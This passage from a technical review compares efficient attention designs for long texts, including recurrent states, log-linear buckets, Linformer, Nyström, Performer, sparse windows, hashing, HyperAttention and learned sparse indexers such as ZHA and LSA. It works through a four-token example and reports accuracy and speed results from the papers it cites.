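Small models often fail at recall long before they run out of capacity. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, compared designs with equal state sizes and found that adding a short convolution raised recall accuracy by about 50 percentage points. The convolution mixes each token with the few tokens just before it, which lets the model combine a key with the value that follows it before writing them to the state.

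This may explain why two other experiments got different results. In *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026), plain linear attention did poorly with 16 or 24 pairs, whatever the size of its state, while a gated version improved as the state grew. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that plain linear attention was among the best designs, but they gave every design a short convolution.

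Boesch and Wee also found that models able to recall 32 pairs did no better than chance when they had to find 4 pairs among distracting tokens. A training schedule organised by distance raised accuracy from 0.021 to 1.000 without any change to the model, so the state had already been large enough.

Lindqvist and Orvieto found the same pattern in language models with about 340 million parameters. For most tokens, four linear designs predicted about as well as full attention. The largest gap was for rare tokens that had appeared at least 512 tokens earlier, after the same preceding token. For these tokens, the linear designs on average gave the correct token about half the probability that full attention did.

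They also asked the models to copy passages of ordinary text, again supplying the correct earlier tokens. On 2,048-token passages, full attention predicted 95.4 percent of the tokens and DeltaNet 56 percent. On 4,096-token passages, DeltaNet predicted about 50 percent, hardly better than without seeing the original. After training on copying, the same model reached 99.8 percent, but its accuracy on text it hadn't seen before fell from 49.4 to 22.4 percent, so this training is not a practical solution by itself.

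A milder change worked better. During the last fifth of training, Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave more weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. Averaged over the four linear designs, accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by 18.5 percentage points, and perplexity, averaged over two tests, rose by 2.0. When they trained Kimi Delta Attention this way from the start, it reached 48.9 percent on fact extraction, against 52.1 percent for full attention with standard training. Full attention also benefited from the new training, so these figures don't show that the two designs are nearly equal when trained the same way.

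### Larger tables and states that grow slowly

A model can hold more pairs if it stores them in separate places instead of adding them together. *Direct access attention* (2026) describes a design with 4,096 addressable cells per head, or 90,112 across 22 heads. It estimates that linear attention with the same key dimension and number of heads holds about 264 pairs before they interfere. The cells take up memory too, so the counting argument still applies.

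Another approach lets the memory grow, but much more slowly than a KV cache. *Log-Linear Attention* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides the earlier tokens into buckets whose sizes are powers of two and keeps a separate state for each bucket. After 13 tokens, the buckets hold 8, 4 and 1. The next token joins the smallest bucket, which then holds 2. After 15 tokens, the buckets hold 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the next token merges them all into one bucket of 16, like a carry in binary addition. For each new token, the model computes how much weight to give each bucket. The number of states grows with log n, and processing n tokens takes on the order of n log n steps.

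Recent tokens are generally in smaller buckets, so there is less interference between them. Older tokens gain little, since after a million tokens the oldest of the seven buckets holds 524,288 tokens in a single state.

Guo and colleagues trained models with roughly 700 to 800 million parameters on texts of 16,000 tokens, then asked them to find a number hidden in a long text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

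| Model | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 24 layers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Mamba-2 | 72.4 | 28.0 | 18.6 |
| Log-linear Mamba-2 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 12.8 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95.8 | 46.8 | 5.0 |
| Log-linear Gated DeltaNet | 95.6 | 59.6 | 9.2 |

The extra states helped most at 8,000 tokens, but at 16,000 all four recurrent models usually failed to find the number. Guo and colleagues report a significant gap to Transformers on all their benchmarks. They ran each language model only once and tuned the bucket weights only a little, so better results may be possible.

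Two later designs change how the buckets work. *Adaptive Memory Decay for Log-Linear Attention* (2026) sets the buckets' weights with a small neural network, so they depend more on the current token. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) adds a second set of buckets anchored at the start of the text.

A memory that grows with log n also eventually becomes too small to store arbitrary text. In a log-linear layer with 16 heads and 128 × 128 states, each bucket adds about 4.2 million bits. Even with every possible bucket in use and no bits wasted, arbitrary text would outgrow that layer's memory at about 5.5 million tokens.

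## Where low-rank, hashing and fixed-pattern approximations lose information

Methods with a fixed-size state replace softmax attention with a different operation. Other methods keep the softmax but approximate the attention matrix, the table of weights that every query gives to every key, without computing all n² entries. Haverbeck and colleagues proved under the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis that no truly subquadratic method can have a useful guarantee on every input, and their bound also holds under the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. These approximations therefore have to rely on some structure in the queries and keys. The best-known ones date from 2020 to 2023, and other designs have since replaced most of them.

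### Four queries that need four different keys

A small example can test most of these methods. Four tokens have two-coordinate keys and values of 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each query is five times the key it should match, so the matching score is 5. The example uses no causal mask and doesn't rescale the scores.

| Query | Key 1 (1, 0) | Key 2 (0, 1) | Key 3 (−1, 0) | Key 4 (0, −1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
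| 1: (−5, 0) | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 30.0 |
| 2: (5, 0) | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 10.3 |
| 3: (0, −5) | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 39.7 |
| 4: (0, 5) | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 20.0 |

The weights are close to a permutation matrix, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rows from which all its rows can be built by scaling and adding. The score matrix has a rank of only 2 because the vectors have two coordinates, but the exponential raises the rank of the weight matrix to 4, the highest possible. A small head dimension therefore doesn't guarantee a low-rank attention matrix.

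In a low-rank method, every row of the attention matrix is a combination of k basic rows, with k much smaller than n. The squared weights of an n × n permutation matrix add up to n, and a rank-k approximation can capture at most k of that total. With n = 4 and k = 2, one of the best approximations gives equal weights to keys 1 and 2 and equal weights to keys 3 and 4, so the outputs become 35, 15, 35 and 15. With a million tokens and k = 256, the best approximation captures less than 0.03 percent of the total.

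### Low-rank projection

*Linformer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) shortens the list of keys before computing any scores. A learned matrix E combines the n keys into k new ones, each a weighted sum over all positions, and a second matrix F does the same for the values. Every query then attends to the k combined keys:

output = softmax(Q(EK)ᵀ/√d) FV

This takes on the order of nkd steps. With a million tokens and k = 256, it computes about 3,900 times fewer scores than full attention.

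Suppose E and F average neighbouring pairs, one of the options Wang and colleagues suggest. In the four-token example, the combined keys are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), with values 15 and 35. The outputs are 34.9, 15.1, 34.9 and 15.1, so queries 1 and 3 produce the same output even though they match different keys.

Wang and colleagues prove that a suitable k depends on the head dimension and the permitted error ε but not on n. However, their error bound is ε times the length of the row of weights times the size of the whole value matrix. With a million tokens, a column of values that are each 1 or −1 has length 1,000. The bound for that column is ε if the row of weights is uniform, because the row then has length 0.001, but it rises to 1,000ε if all the weight is on one key, because the row then has length 1. The true output is never larger than 1 in magnitude in either case.

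The paper also presents a theorem that attention is low-rank for any queries and keys. This is compatible with the permutation example because the theorem treats one column of values at a time, and for a single column even a rank-1 matrix can give the exact outputs. The proof also assumes that a random projection preserves every inner product to within a fraction ε of its value. This assumption fails when the inner product is zero, because the projected vectors are rarely exactly perpendicular.

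The evidence from trained models was better, at least on short texts. In RoBERTa, a language model that reads 512 tokens at a time, Wang and colleagues found that a few components accounted for most of the attention matrix, especially in the higher layers. On four classification tasks, the best Linformer with k = 256 averaged 92.30, compared with 92.25 for RoBERTa. But k was half the number of tokens, and these tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, don't require a model to retrieve many separate items from a long text.

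Linformer is also poorly suited to generating text. E and F have a separate weight for each position, so the maximum length must be fixed in advance. The combined keys mix earlier tokens with later ones, which makes a causal mask difficult to apply (*Efficient Transformers* survey, 2020).

### Nyström methods

The Nyström method reconstructs a large matrix from a few of its rows and columns. It can't be applied directly to softmax weights, because each weight is divided by the sum of a whole row, and finding that sum requires every score in the row. *Nyströmformer* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) gets around this as follows:

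1. Cut the sequence into m segments, and average the queries and keys in each to get m landmark queries and m landmark keys.
2. Compute softmax attention from all the queries to the landmark keys, from the landmark queries to the landmark keys, and from the landmark queries to all the keys.
3. Multiply the first table by the pseudoinverse of the second (a form of inverse that exists for every matrix), then by the third, and then by the values.

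With a fixed number of landmarks, computation grows linearly with sequence length. Xiong and colleagues found that 64 landmarks were often enough. For 8,192 tokens, their method took 12.3 milliseconds, compared with 155.4 for full attention.

Xiong and colleagues prove that their landmark approximation converges to full attention if every query and every key coincides with a landmark. When all the tokens are different, this requires as many landmarks as tokens. They add that fewer landmarks can work well if the attention matrix has low rank.

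In the four-token example with two segments, the queries in each segment cancel out, so both landmark queries are (0, 0). They attend equally to all four keys, and the method returns 25, the average of the four values, for every query.

WildCat, the 2026 method described earlier, belongs to the same family but selects actual keys instead of averaging neighbours, so the selected keys stay intact.

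### Random features

The Performer, introduced in *Rethinking Attention with Performers* (Choromanski, Likhosherstov and colleagues, 2020), replaces the exponential with an inner product of random features. Like the polynomial method, it can then combine all the keys and values into running totals. It draws m random vectors ω from a normal distribution and computes one feature for each:

φⱼ(x) = exp(ωⱼ · x − |x|²/2) / √m

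The total cost is on the order of nmd steps. The estimate is unbiased, which means that the average of φ(q) · φ(k) over all possible random draws is exactly exp(q · k). But a single draw can be far off. Dividing the typical error by the true value gives

√((exp(|q + k|²) − 1) / m)

Since |q + k|² is at least four times the score q · k, the number of features needed for a given relative error grows at least as fast as exp(4 q · k). The table gives the number needed for a typical error of 10 percent in the best case, when the query and key are identical.

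| Score | Features needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 298,000 |
| 5 | 4.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 7 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

Sharp recall among a million keys requires the matching key's score to exceed the others by about 14, so that score must reach about 7 even if the scores are centred on zero. The four-token example has a matching score of 5, so estimating its 16 weights this way would take tens of billions of features.

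With too few features, the estimate of a score's exponential is usually far too low and occasionally far too high. For a score of 5, the exponential is 148, but half of all single-feature estimates are below 0.007. Rare, very large estimates bring the average up to the correct value.

Choromanski and colleagues also give a guarantee for a version that uses sines and cosines. The number of features it needs doesn't depend on n but grows with the exponential of twice the largest possible score. With the score bound of 55 measured in Qwen2.5-7B, that exponential is about 6 × 10⁴⁷.

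Sines and cosines can also be negative, so the estimated softmax denominator can be near or below zero. *Flow-based Spectral Kernel Learning for Nonstationary Attention* (2026) simulated this and found that adding features made unstable denominators rarer but didn't eliminate them. The Performer's exponential features avoid this problem because they are always positive, but they don't solve the problem of sharp attention, which *Bernstein-Schur Kernels* (2026) also identifies as the hard case for a related kind of random feature.

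The Performer makes its random vectors perpendicular to each other to reduce the error. With 128 features and d = 128, the reduction Choromanski and colleagues prove is about 4 percent of the squared error at a score of 1 and a negligible share at a score of 5. *FAVOR#* (Likhosherstov, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tuned the features to the data and cut the variance by a factor of at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With a reduction of that size, a score of 7 would still require about 7 billion features.

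These figures describe errors in single weights, but the error in attention's output can behave differently. The output is one estimate divided by another, so errors that raise or lower both partly cancel. *Variance-Reducing Couplings for Random Features* (2024) found that one method of reducing the variance left the output error essentially unchanged, while a method that maximised the variance improved the output.

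A model can also adapt to the approximation during training. Choromanski and colleagues trained a 36-layer Performer on protein sequences, and it was as accurate as a model with full attention, while Linformer did significantly worse. When they transferred the weights of a trained Transformer to a Performer, accuracy dropped to 0.07 but recovered after a little more training.

In *Data-Aware Random Feature Kernel for Transformers* (2026), Farzam, Mobahi and colleagues replaced the attention in Gemma, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, with random-feature approximations. Gemma's queries and keys vary more in some directions than in others, but the Performer draws its random vectors evenly in all directions. Learning which directions to favour narrowed the gap between the Performer and full attention but did not close it.

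Much current work no longer approximates the softmax. *Flexformer* (2026) learns its own measure of similarity between queries and keys, while the gated and delta-rule models in the previous section change how the memory is updated.

### Fixed patterns

In the simplest fixed pattern, a sliding window, each query attends to only the w most recent keys. Longformer (2020) adds a few global tokens, such as the words of a question, that attend to every token and that every token attends to. BigBird (2020) combines a window and global tokens with a few randomly chosen keys per query. Both scale linearly with n when the window size and the number of extra connections are fixed.

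The speed-up depends on the sequence length. Xiong and colleagues timed Longformer's attention with a window of 257 tokens. On 8,192 tokens it took 36.2 milliseconds, about a quarter of the time full attention took, but on 512 tokens it was three times slower than full attention.

If the keys outside the pattern would have received a share δ of a query's weight, dropping them changes the output by at most 2δ times the largest value. A fixed pattern is therefore accurate when almost all the weight falls inside it, however sharp the attention is. When the important key lies outside, the softmax redistributes its weight among the remaining keys. With a window of two tokens in the example, query 4 can read only keys 3 and 4, so it puts 99 percent of its weight on key 3 and returns 30.1 instead of 20.

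Information from outside the window can still arrive indirectly, through the tokens in between. With a window of 4,096 tokens, it can move at most 4,095 positions per layer, so crossing a million tokens takes at least 245 layers, and a 64-layer model can't connect tokens more than about 262,000 positions apart. The tokens along the way must also pass the information on before a later query determines whether it is needed. During decoding, such a model stores only the last 4,096 keys and values in each layer, so its memory has a fixed size and the counting limit from the previous section applies.

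Global tokens shorten the path to two steps, but all information sent this way has to fit into their vectors. If each token in the second half of a million-token text needs a different token from the first half, and those tokens are arbitrary, the vectors have to carry 8.5 million bits, at 17 bits per token. A layer with 64 global tokens, each with a vector of 1,024 16-bit numbers, can hold only about 1 million bits. Random connections help little with direct retrieval, because three random keys out of a million have a three-in-a-million chance of including the right one.

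Sliding windows are still common in language models, but usually in hybrid models where other layers use full attention.

### Hashing

Reformer (2020) chooses keys by content instead of position. Like ANNA, it gives each token an address by locality-sensitive hashing. It then sorts the tokens by address, cuts the sorted list into blocks of equal size, and computes attention only within each block and its neighbour. Several rounds with different hashes reduce the risk of missing a match.

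Reformer's computation grows in proportion to n log n. Wang and colleagues report that the constant factor is large, and that Reformer became faster than full attention only beyond 2,048 tokens.

Hashing can miss a match by chance. Two vectors at an angle of θ degrees fall on the same side of a random plane with probability 1 − θ/180. With eight planes per hash and eight rounds, a simple hash of this kind misses a key 20 degrees from the query about 2 percent of the time, and a key 60 degrees away about 73 percent of the time. The best match can be at a wide angle because the inner product also depends on the key's length. A key of length 3 at 60 degrees scores higher than a key of length 1 pointing in the query's direction.

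Hashing can also lose information when many keys are similar. If 10,000 keys point in nearly the same direction, the hash can't separate them, and a block of 256 contains any particular one only about 2.6 percent of the time. This does little harm if the keys have similar values, but it matters if the output depends on one specific entry.

Hashing suits the four-token example, since every query points in the same direction as its matching key. But Reformer can't represent this example because it uses the same vector for a token's query and its key, which makes the angle between two tokens the same in both directions. Token 1's match is token 3, whose match is token 4, whose match is token 2, whose match is token 1. For each token to be closest to its match, the angle would have to shrink at every step of this chain, which is impossible because the chain ends where it began.

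### Sampling

A method can pick some keys at random and scale up their contribution instead of searching for the important ones. KDEformer (2023) first estimates the total weight each key receives, then samples the heavier keys more often. *HyperAttention* (Han, Jayaram and colleagues, 2023) reports that KDEformer takes about n^1.173 steps if the entries are bounded, but that its estimation step isn't efficient in practice.

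HyperAttention combines sampling with hashing:

1. Hash the queries and keys, sort both by address, and compute exact attention inside blocks along the diagonal of the sorted table. This is meant to catch the large weights.
2. Sample a few keys at random and use them to estimate the contribution of all the rest.
3. For a causal mask, split the sequence in half, treat the block between the halves as unmasked attention, and repeat within each half.

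Han and colleagues prove that this takes n^(1+o(1)) steps for fixed d if the table meets two conditions. The row sums must be similar once the large entries are removed, and the squares of the weights that any one key receives must add up to little more than 1/n. That sum is exactly 1/n for every key under uniform attention, but 1 under a permutation matrix. The second condition applies to the whole table, including the large entries, so a permutation matrix violates it even if hashing finds every match.

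The guarantee is also weak at practical sizes. The formula for the number of samples includes a factor of 1/ε⁶. Ignoring constants, it gives about 14 million samples for a million keys and ε = 0.1, even when attention is perfectly uniform, while the experiments used 256.

Han and colleagues tested the second condition in ChatGLM2-6B, a language model with 28 attention layers. The relevant quantity fell as the text grew from 1,000 to 9,000 tokens, as the theorem requires. But they left out the first 32 keys, which often received very large weights. They also averaged over all heads and layers, so a few heads that perform sharp recall would hardly affect the result.

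They then replaced attention in the model's final layers without further training and tested the model on texts of 32,768 tokens. Inference became 50 percent faster, while perplexity rose from 5.6 to 6.3. Replacing all the layers made attention 2.3 times as fast, but perplexity rose to about 12. The table shows scores on different kinds of task, each on its own scale.

| Task | Full attention | 14 layers replaced | 21 layers replaced | All 28 replaced |
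|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about one document | 80.6 | 71.3 | 44.8 | 27.1 |
| Questions about several documents | 68.1 | 63.0 | 48.9 | 22.7 |
| Summarisation | 53.1 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 46.3 |
| Learning from a few examples | 186.6 | 169.0 | 150.4 | 65.7 |
| Synthetic tasks | 84.0 | 80.0 | 31.0 | 8.3 |
| Code completion | 99.6 | 92.1 | 82.6 | 73.7 |

When all layers were replaced, the score for summarisation fell by 13 percent and the score for questions about one document fell by 66 percent. The score for the synthetic tasks, which include finding the passage that matches a description, fell by 90 percent. Summarisation may have suffered less because a summary can draw on many parts of a text, while the answer to a question often depends on one passage.

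The speed-up for a single layer was much larger on longer inputs. With 131,072 tokens, HyperAttention ran up to 54 times as fast as exact attention when neither used a causal mask, but 5.4 times as fast when both did. Language models need the mask, so the smaller speed-up applies to them.

### Sharp matches in unpredictable places

All these methods work when attention is spread over many keys. If each value is 1 or −1, averaging the values of 256 random keys estimates the uniform average over a million keys with a typical error of about 0.06. If all the weight is on one key, a sample of that size includes it only 0.026 percent of the time. Polynomial approximations have the same weakness because they require small entries, which Gupta and colleagues note force the weights to be nearly uniform.

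Sharp attention is also easy to approximate when its position is predictable. A window covers recent tokens, and global tokens cover a known question or instruction. Hashing can find matches at other positions if their key vectors point in nearly the same direction as the query. Sharp attention remains hard to approximate when the match could be anywhere in the text and can't be found from a simple address, such as a hash code.

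Combining methods helps when each covers a different part of the table. HyperAttention does this with hashing and sampling, while the method of Aliakbarpour and colleagues computes large entries exactly and approximates the rest with a polynomial. But a combination still fails if the part meant to find the important keys misses them.

Early benchmarks contained few such cases, which may explain why the approximations looked promising. Xiong and colleagues compared several approximations on the Long Range Arena, a set of five classification tasks with inputs of 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, using models with only two layers. In one of the tasks, ListOps, the model must compute the result of nested operations on lists of digits.

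| Model | ListOps | Text classification | Average of five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 37.10 | 65.02 | 58.77 |
| Nyströmformer | 37.15 | 65.52 | 58.95 |
| Linformer | 37.25 | 55.91 | 55.59 |
| Reformer | 19.05 | 64.88 | 55.04 |
| Performer | 18.80 | 63.81 | 53.63 |

Nyströmformer slightly outscored full attention, although it can't distinguish the four queries in the example. A benchmark is a poor test of recall of individual tokens if averaging neighbouring tokens doesn't lower the score. Full attention also scored low, so these small models may not have learned to use the abilities that the approximations lack.

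Recent models that select keys by content generally train a small component to predict which keys are relevant to each query, instead of using a fixed hash or random sample.

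## Choosing which tokens to read: learned sparse attention and the cost of the search

In learned sparse attention, a small trained component in each layer, called an indexer, picks k keys for each query (for example, 2,048). The layer then computes ordinary softmax attention over only those keys. The layer keeps every key and value in the KV cache, so a key skipped for one query is still available to later ones.

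A query can do well with very few keys if they are the right ones. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Kubicek, Caciolai et al., 2026) tested this on the language model Qwen-3.8-27B by computing every score, then letting each query attend only to the 512 keys with the most attention, plus the first four tokens and the latest 512. On texts of 128,000 tokens, each query used 0.8 percent of the keys. The model kept 98 percent of full attention's accuracy on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that involve finding and combining information in long texts. For finding a single fact, 16 selected keys were enough.

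The indexer doesn't have to find exactly the top keys either. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), a paper on a related design, reports that the keys an indexer chose matched only 56 to 66 percent of the true top 2,048 but accounted for 95 to 98 percent of the attention.

### An indexer that scores every key

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention in 2025. For each query, the system's indexer scores every earlier key and passes the highest-scoring ones to attention (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026, *HISA*). Indexers of this kind need less compute per score than full attention because they use fewer heads, shorter vectors and lower-precision numbers, but the number of scores is still quadratic in the sequence length.

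A causal pass over a million tokens has 5 × 10¹¹ query-key pairs. With k = 2,048, the attention step covers only about 2 × 10⁹ of them, but the indexer still scores all 5 × 10¹¹. If the indexer used a tenth as much compute per pair as full attention, the layer would run about 9.6 times as fast. On longer texts, the speed-up would approach 10 but never exceed it.

DeepSeek's later designs raise that limit. According to Kubicek and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4's Compressed Sparse Attention merges every four keys into one before scoring. In the example, this would raise the limit from 10 to 40. DeepSeek-V4.1 also reuses one layer's selection in the layers that follow. Each change divides the indexer's work by a constant, so the work still grows with the square of the text's length.

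Kubicek and colleagues measured an indexer that scores blocks of four keys in Qwen-3.8-27B, which normally uses full attention. The table shows how long the model took to read a prompt and produce its first token on eight Nvidia H200 processors.

| Tokens | Full attention | With the indexer | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512,000 | 21.7 seconds | 13.5 seconds | 1.6 times |
| 1 million | 65.3 seconds | 28.4 seconds | 2.3 times |
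| 10 million | 76 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 8.0 times |

The sparse version took about 10 percent longer than full attention to produce each later token. In a different set-up on newer B300 processors, where every processor repeated the indexer's whole scan, the sparse version also read the prompt more slowly at all three lengths.

As texts get longer, the search takes up most of the time. In one layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model that uses an indexer of this kind, the indexer accounted for 98 percent of the prefill time at 10 million tokens. Kubicek and colleagues calculate that if the indexer took no time, the layer would be 58 times faster in prefill and 8.9 times faster in decoding.

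### What a block summary can hide

An indexer can scan less by dividing the text into blocks, scoring one summary of each, and reading all the keys in the highest-scoring blocks. A method called MoBA summarises each block by averaging its keys, while Native Sparse Attention (NSA) uses a learned summary. With 64 keys per block, the indexer computes 64 times fewer scores. But if each query still checks every block, the total number of scores remains quadratic in the length of the text, as *Superlinear Multi-Step Attention* (2026) points out.

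Averaging can also hide an important key, because an average key's score is the average of the individual scores, while softmax weights depend on the exponentials of those scores. The table compares two blocks of 64 keys for the same query.

| Block | Scores of its keys | Score of the average key | Total weight before normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One at 14, 63 at 0 | 0.22 | 1,202,667 |
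| B | All at 1 | 1 | 174 |

An indexer that ranked these blocks by their average keys would choose B, although full attention would put 99.99 percent of the weight on A.

Kubicek and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared blocks of 8, 16 and 64 keys with the total number of selected keys held fixed. All three matched the original model at short lengths, but as the text grew, accuracy fell earlier with larger blocks.

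HISA computes fewer scores by choosing blocks of keys first and then scoring only the keys inside them. With a million keys in blocks of 128, a query that selects 64 blocks would need about 7,800 block scores and 8,200 key scores instead of a million key scores. The total across all queries still grows quadratically if the block size is fixed. If the block size grew in proportion to √n, the total would grow as n^1.5, which is subquadratic, but at a million tokens each block's summary would have to represent 1,000 keys.

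Another option is to group keys by similarity instead of position, so that the average of a group resembles its members. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) finds that the average can still rank groups in the wrong order. Better ranking recovers only part of the lost attention, because the selected groups also contain keys of little use, which take up space.

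### Zyphra Hierarchical Attention

A tree can further reduce the computation needed for the search, because rejecting a large block rules out everything inside it. *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, Zyphra Hierarchical Attention (ZHA). ZHA groups every C consecutive keys into a chunk, every C chunks into a larger chunk, and so on for L levels. With C = 4 and L = 6, a top-level chunk covers 4,096 keys, so a text of 262,144 tokens has 64 top-level chunks.

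ZHA avoids plain averages. It estimates the logarithm of the total weight that a query q would give to a chunk's keys:

F(q) = log Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

To approximate F with little compute, ZHA uses a small set of learned vectors called reference queries. Each one gives a linear approximation to F that is exact at that query. The approximation consists of a constant and a summary key, which is the average of the chunk's keys weighted by the reference query's attention. ZHA takes the largest of these approximations as the chunk's score.

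For example, suppose the vectors have one coordinate and the reference queries are 1 and −1. For a query of 2, two chunks with two keys each compare as follows:

| Keys in the chunk | Score of the average key | ZHA's estimate | True value of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 0 | 5.99 | 6.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2.69 | 2.69 |

The average key would favour the second chunk, while ZHA correctly favours the first. F is convex, so a straight-line approximation never overestimates it. ZHA can therefore undervalue a chunk if none of its reference queries puts much weight on the key that matters.

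The search starts with the top-level chunks. At each level, it keeps the smallest set of chunks that holds a share p of the estimated weight, then repeats the choice among the smaller chunks inside them. When the search reaches individual keys, the model computes ordinary attention over them. The model always reads the first token and the most recent incomplete chunk.

The fractions of weight kept at each level multiply. If the estimates were perfect and each level kept exactly 95 percent of the weight, six levels would keep 74 percent. At 80 percent per level, they would keep 26 percent. In a three-level tree with p = 0.9, Lufkin and colleagues measured a median of 78 to 80 percent, slightly more than the 73 percent expected from this calculation.

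This compounding complicates the claim that ZHA is subquadratic. The tree must gain levels as the text grows, because at a fixed depth the number of top-level chunks grows in proportion to n. If p stays the same as levels are added, the share of attention that survives tends to zero. If p rises to compensate, the search eventually opens nearly every chunk and becomes quadratic. Lufkin and colleagues say that p must follow the rate at which relevant information accumulates in the text.

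Some evidence suggests that this rate is slow. In six fiction books, at lengths up to about 256,000 tokens, the number of keys that held a fixed share of the attention in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B grew more slowly than the text. But different queries needed different keys, and the later queries together used a large part of the cache, so permanently deleting unused keys would have removed some that later queries needed.

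Lufkin and colleagues also write that text made of random tokens, with queries spread evenly over it, would require full quadratic attention. Exact recall on such text needs memory that grows with the text's length, but a hash table can do it in about linear time, as the second section showed.

### ZHA's accuracy

Converting a model to ZHA leaves its original weights unchanged and trains only the reference queries. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, these queries contain 81,920 numbers, compared with 34.66 billion in the model. They are trained by distillation, which means they learn to reproduce the share of attention that the original model gives to each chunk at each level. Training used about a billion tokens, in sequences of 32,768.

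With p = 0.95, the converted model performed about as well as the original on tests of mathematics, science and programming. On RULER at 256,000 tokens, the six-level tree scored 93.3 percent, compared with 96.0 percent for full attention, while reading between 1 and 6 percent of the keys. With p = 0.7, which prunes more, the six-level tree solved only 44.0 percent of the problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 93.1 percent for full attention.

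The six-level tree also beat MiniMax Sparse Attention, a block method, by 12.7 percentage points on long-document questions while reading a similar number of keys. That comparison somewhat favours ZHA, because Lufkin and colleagues trained only the MiniMax indexer, while the method's developers also train the rest of the model to work with the selected keys.

Results were worse on Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B, an Nvidia model without explicit positional encodings. Reasoning and programming scores stayed close to the original model's, but RULER scores fell by 25.3 percentage points with the six-level tree and by 10.2 with a single level of 256-token chunks.

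### Latent Sparse Attention

Latent Sparse Attention (LSA), the method of Kubicek and colleagues, groups keys by similarity. The version for existing models works as follows:

1. Convert each key to a vector of 64 coordinates and length 1, then add up every four consecutive vectors.
2. Within each block of 512 tokens, repeatedly merge the most similar groups until 64 are left, with an average of eight keys each. Store the average direction of each group, called its centroid.
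3. For each query, score the centroids and collect up to 4,096 keys from the best groups.
4. Compute ordinary attention over those keys, the first four tokens and the latest 512.

In the flat version, each query scores every centroid. The number of centroids grows in proportion to the text, reaching about 1.3 million for 10 million tokens, so the search is still quadratic. The tree version groups the centroids into larger and larger clusters. Its search keeps the best 2,048 clusters at each level and checks about four members of each, plus any that the method hasn't grouped yet. The number of levels grows with log n, so the total work for n queries grows as n log n.

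As with ZHA, distillation leaves the original model unchanged. It trains only the projections that produce the short vectors, on 352 million tokens from documents of up to a million tokens each.

On Qwen-3.8-27B, flat LSA stayed within 5 points of full attention up to a million tokens. At 10 million, it scored 63.9 on RULER, against 59.9 for full attention. Kubicek and colleagues had to extend the model's positional encoding by a factor of 40 to reach that length, and full attention did poorly there, so the higher score doesn't mean that LSA is more accurate in general.

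GLM-5.3-Flash is a harder test of the tree. At 10 million tokens, the flat version scored 66.8 on RULER, within 4 points of the original sparse attention, but the tree, which is the subquadratic version, scored only 55.8. On three tasks where the original scored 100, the tree scored between 55 and 60. Kubicek and colleagues suggest that training the whole model with the sparse search might help, but they haven't tested this.

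They also trained models with about 0.5 billion parameters from scratch to compare flat LSA with two methods that select blocks of 64 tokens. PISA uses a tree to find the blocks, while NSA scans every block. Each sparse method read about 2,560 keys per query. The table shows their RULER scores.

| Attention | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 53.9 | 38.1 | 34.7 |
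| LSA, flat | 52.2 | 38.4 | 32.2 |
| NSA | 39.4 | 25.2 | 19.2 |
| PISA | 56.2 | 26.6 | 14.6 |

### Which speed-ups are measured

Kubicek and colleagues timed working software, while the speed-ups for ZHA come from a model of the processor's arithmetic speed, memory traffic and parallelism. Lufkin and colleagues haven't released optimised code.

| Method and task | Tokens | Speed-up | Compared with | Basis |
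|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA flat, one layer, prefill | 10 million | 72.4 times | Full attention | Measured |
| LSA flat, whole model, time to first token | 1 million | 1.5 times | Full attention | Measured |
| LSA flat, whole model, time to first token | 10 million | 9.2 times | Full attention | Measured |
| LSA flat, one layer, prefill | 10 million | 22.7 times | Sparse attention in GLM-5.3-Flash | Measured |
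| LSA tree, one layer, prefill | 100 million | Over 90 times | Sparse attention in GLM-5.3-Flash | Extrapolated |
| ZHA, attention in decoding | 256,000 | About 2 times | Full attention | Modelled |
| ZHA, attention in decoding | 1 billion | 373 to 417 times | Full attention | Modelled |

All the measured figures in the table are for flat LSA, which is still quadratic. In the whole-model tests, the tree version was slightly slower than the flat one at reading prompts of up to 10 million tokens, and it was faster only in the extrapolation beyond that length. The speedup is smaller for the whole model than for a single layer because many of the model's layers and operations don't use this attention.

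For ZHA, the speed-up of about 2 is more relevant than the larger ones, because the accuracy tests stopped at 256,000 tokens. At that length, one configuration scored 96.4 percent on RULER with a modelled speed-up of 1.93. The larger speed-ups apply to lengths at which nobody has tested whether the search still finds the right keys.

Neither method shrinks the KV cache. At 10 million tokens, the cache for one layer of GLM-5.3-Flash takes up 10 gibibytes, and LSA's index adds about 246 mebibytes.

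### SubQ

The company Subquadratic says that its models take linear time both to select tokens and to attend to them. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*, reports that the company launched in May 2026 with $29 million in seed funding and a model called SubQ, which it said could read 12 million tokens.

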